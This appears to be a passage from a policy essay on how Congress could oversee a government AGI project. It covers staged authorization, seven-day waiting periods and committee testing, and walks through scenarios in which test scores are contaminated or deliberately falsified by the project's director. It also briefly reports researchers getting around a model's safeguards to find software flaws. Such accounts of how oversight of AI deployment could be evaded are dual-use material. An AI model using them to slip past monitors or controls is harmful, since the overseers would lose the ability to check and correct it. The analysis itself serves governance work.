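Congress can also grant authority in advance. The 2008 law let the Treasury use $250 billion at once and another $100 billion after the president certified a need for it. The last $350 billion required a written plan, which Congress had 15 days to reject under a fast procedure. An AGI law could similarly authorize the use of a model in stages. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a board could approve internal use for some purposes and not others. For example, the model could look for security flaws in the project's own network from the first day, running on isolated computers,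 while work on its successor waited.

Without such a design, the government would have to improvise. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, blamed the government's actions in June on a lack of preparation, with "no hiring of experts" (PYMNTS, citing Politico). When Anthropic lost its models, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process set out in statute.

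Most of the project's work could continue during the seven-day wait. Engineers could keep using older models, test the new one and prepare the next training run. Companies already spend weeks testing before a public release, so much of the wait would overlap with work that a careful project would do anyway. The government has also accepted longer delays when it wanted them, as in June, when it kept two leading American models off the market for 18 days, though the order didn't necessarily stop research inside the company.

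A coup that used AI soldiers might be as permanent as a defeat, though the objection also assumes that an abuse of power at home would be temporary. Anyone planning a coup would have good reason to use the race as a justification. Marsh warns that a race makes it easier for leaders to claim that they need exclusive access to the models and that transparency would slow the country down. In the race strategy Marsh describes, the United States would build a lead of at least a year and then use that time to make AI safe. A week would be about 2% of a one-year lead.

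The objection is strongest if the rival is only days away. Congress can't judge this from a phone call, so the notice should include the intelligence behind the claim. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a division of the project to track rivals' progress, and its estimates could go to both committees every month. If the evidence is convincing, a majority of each chamber could waive the wait. If the president can't win those majorities, the evidence is probably weaker than the project's leaders believe.

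### If the result is a false alarm

Suppose that on Thursday the testers discover that answers to many of the tasks had leaked into the training data. On new tasks, the model scores only 60 hours.

Under leaders-only briefings, the project has been using the model since Monday, and its engineers are disappointed with it. Nothing requires officials to correct what they told the members, who may support a larger budget because of the wrong score. Under either of the other designs, committee staff would test the model on their own tasks and could find the mistake. The full design would also have delayed use of the model, which was weaker than the project's staff thought, by a few days. Four false alarms a year, each causing the full week's delay, would add up to 28 days.

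The safety board should be able to end the wait as soon as a retest shows the model is below the reporting level. The committees can't have that power under *Chadha*.

The June order may have been a false alarm. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government lifted the controls after the company added a filter to block the technique. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often. The published accounts mention no deadline for a retest, so the company could only negotiate.

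### If the executive hides the result

Now suppose the director tells the testers to record 90 hours instead of 140 and puts the model to work on Monday without telling Congress. Leaders-only briefings would fail completely, because the four members would hear nothing and have no way to check.

The other two designs would lose their main protection too. Without a notice, the committees wouldn't know there was anything to question. The seven-day wait would still apply, but nobody outside the project would enforce it. The computers wouldn't block the work either, since the director could sign the order they require.

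The remaining safeguards depend on people and records. A tester who refused to falsify the score could go to the inspector general, and a credible complaint would reach both committees within about two weeks. Committee staff could run their own monthly test and get a score of 140. On September 1, day 18, the director would have to sign a false monthly statement. The logs are a weaker safeguard because, if the model used a tenth of a site's chips, the project might pass that off as repairs and idle time.

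The full design would provide one more chance. Training a successor above the legal ceiling would occupy a large share of the chips for weeks, which is much harder to disguise than one model's daily use. The director would have to either ask Congress for permission, which would draw attention to the model that had helped design the successor, or start the run illegally with hundreds of engineers who could go to prison for taking part.
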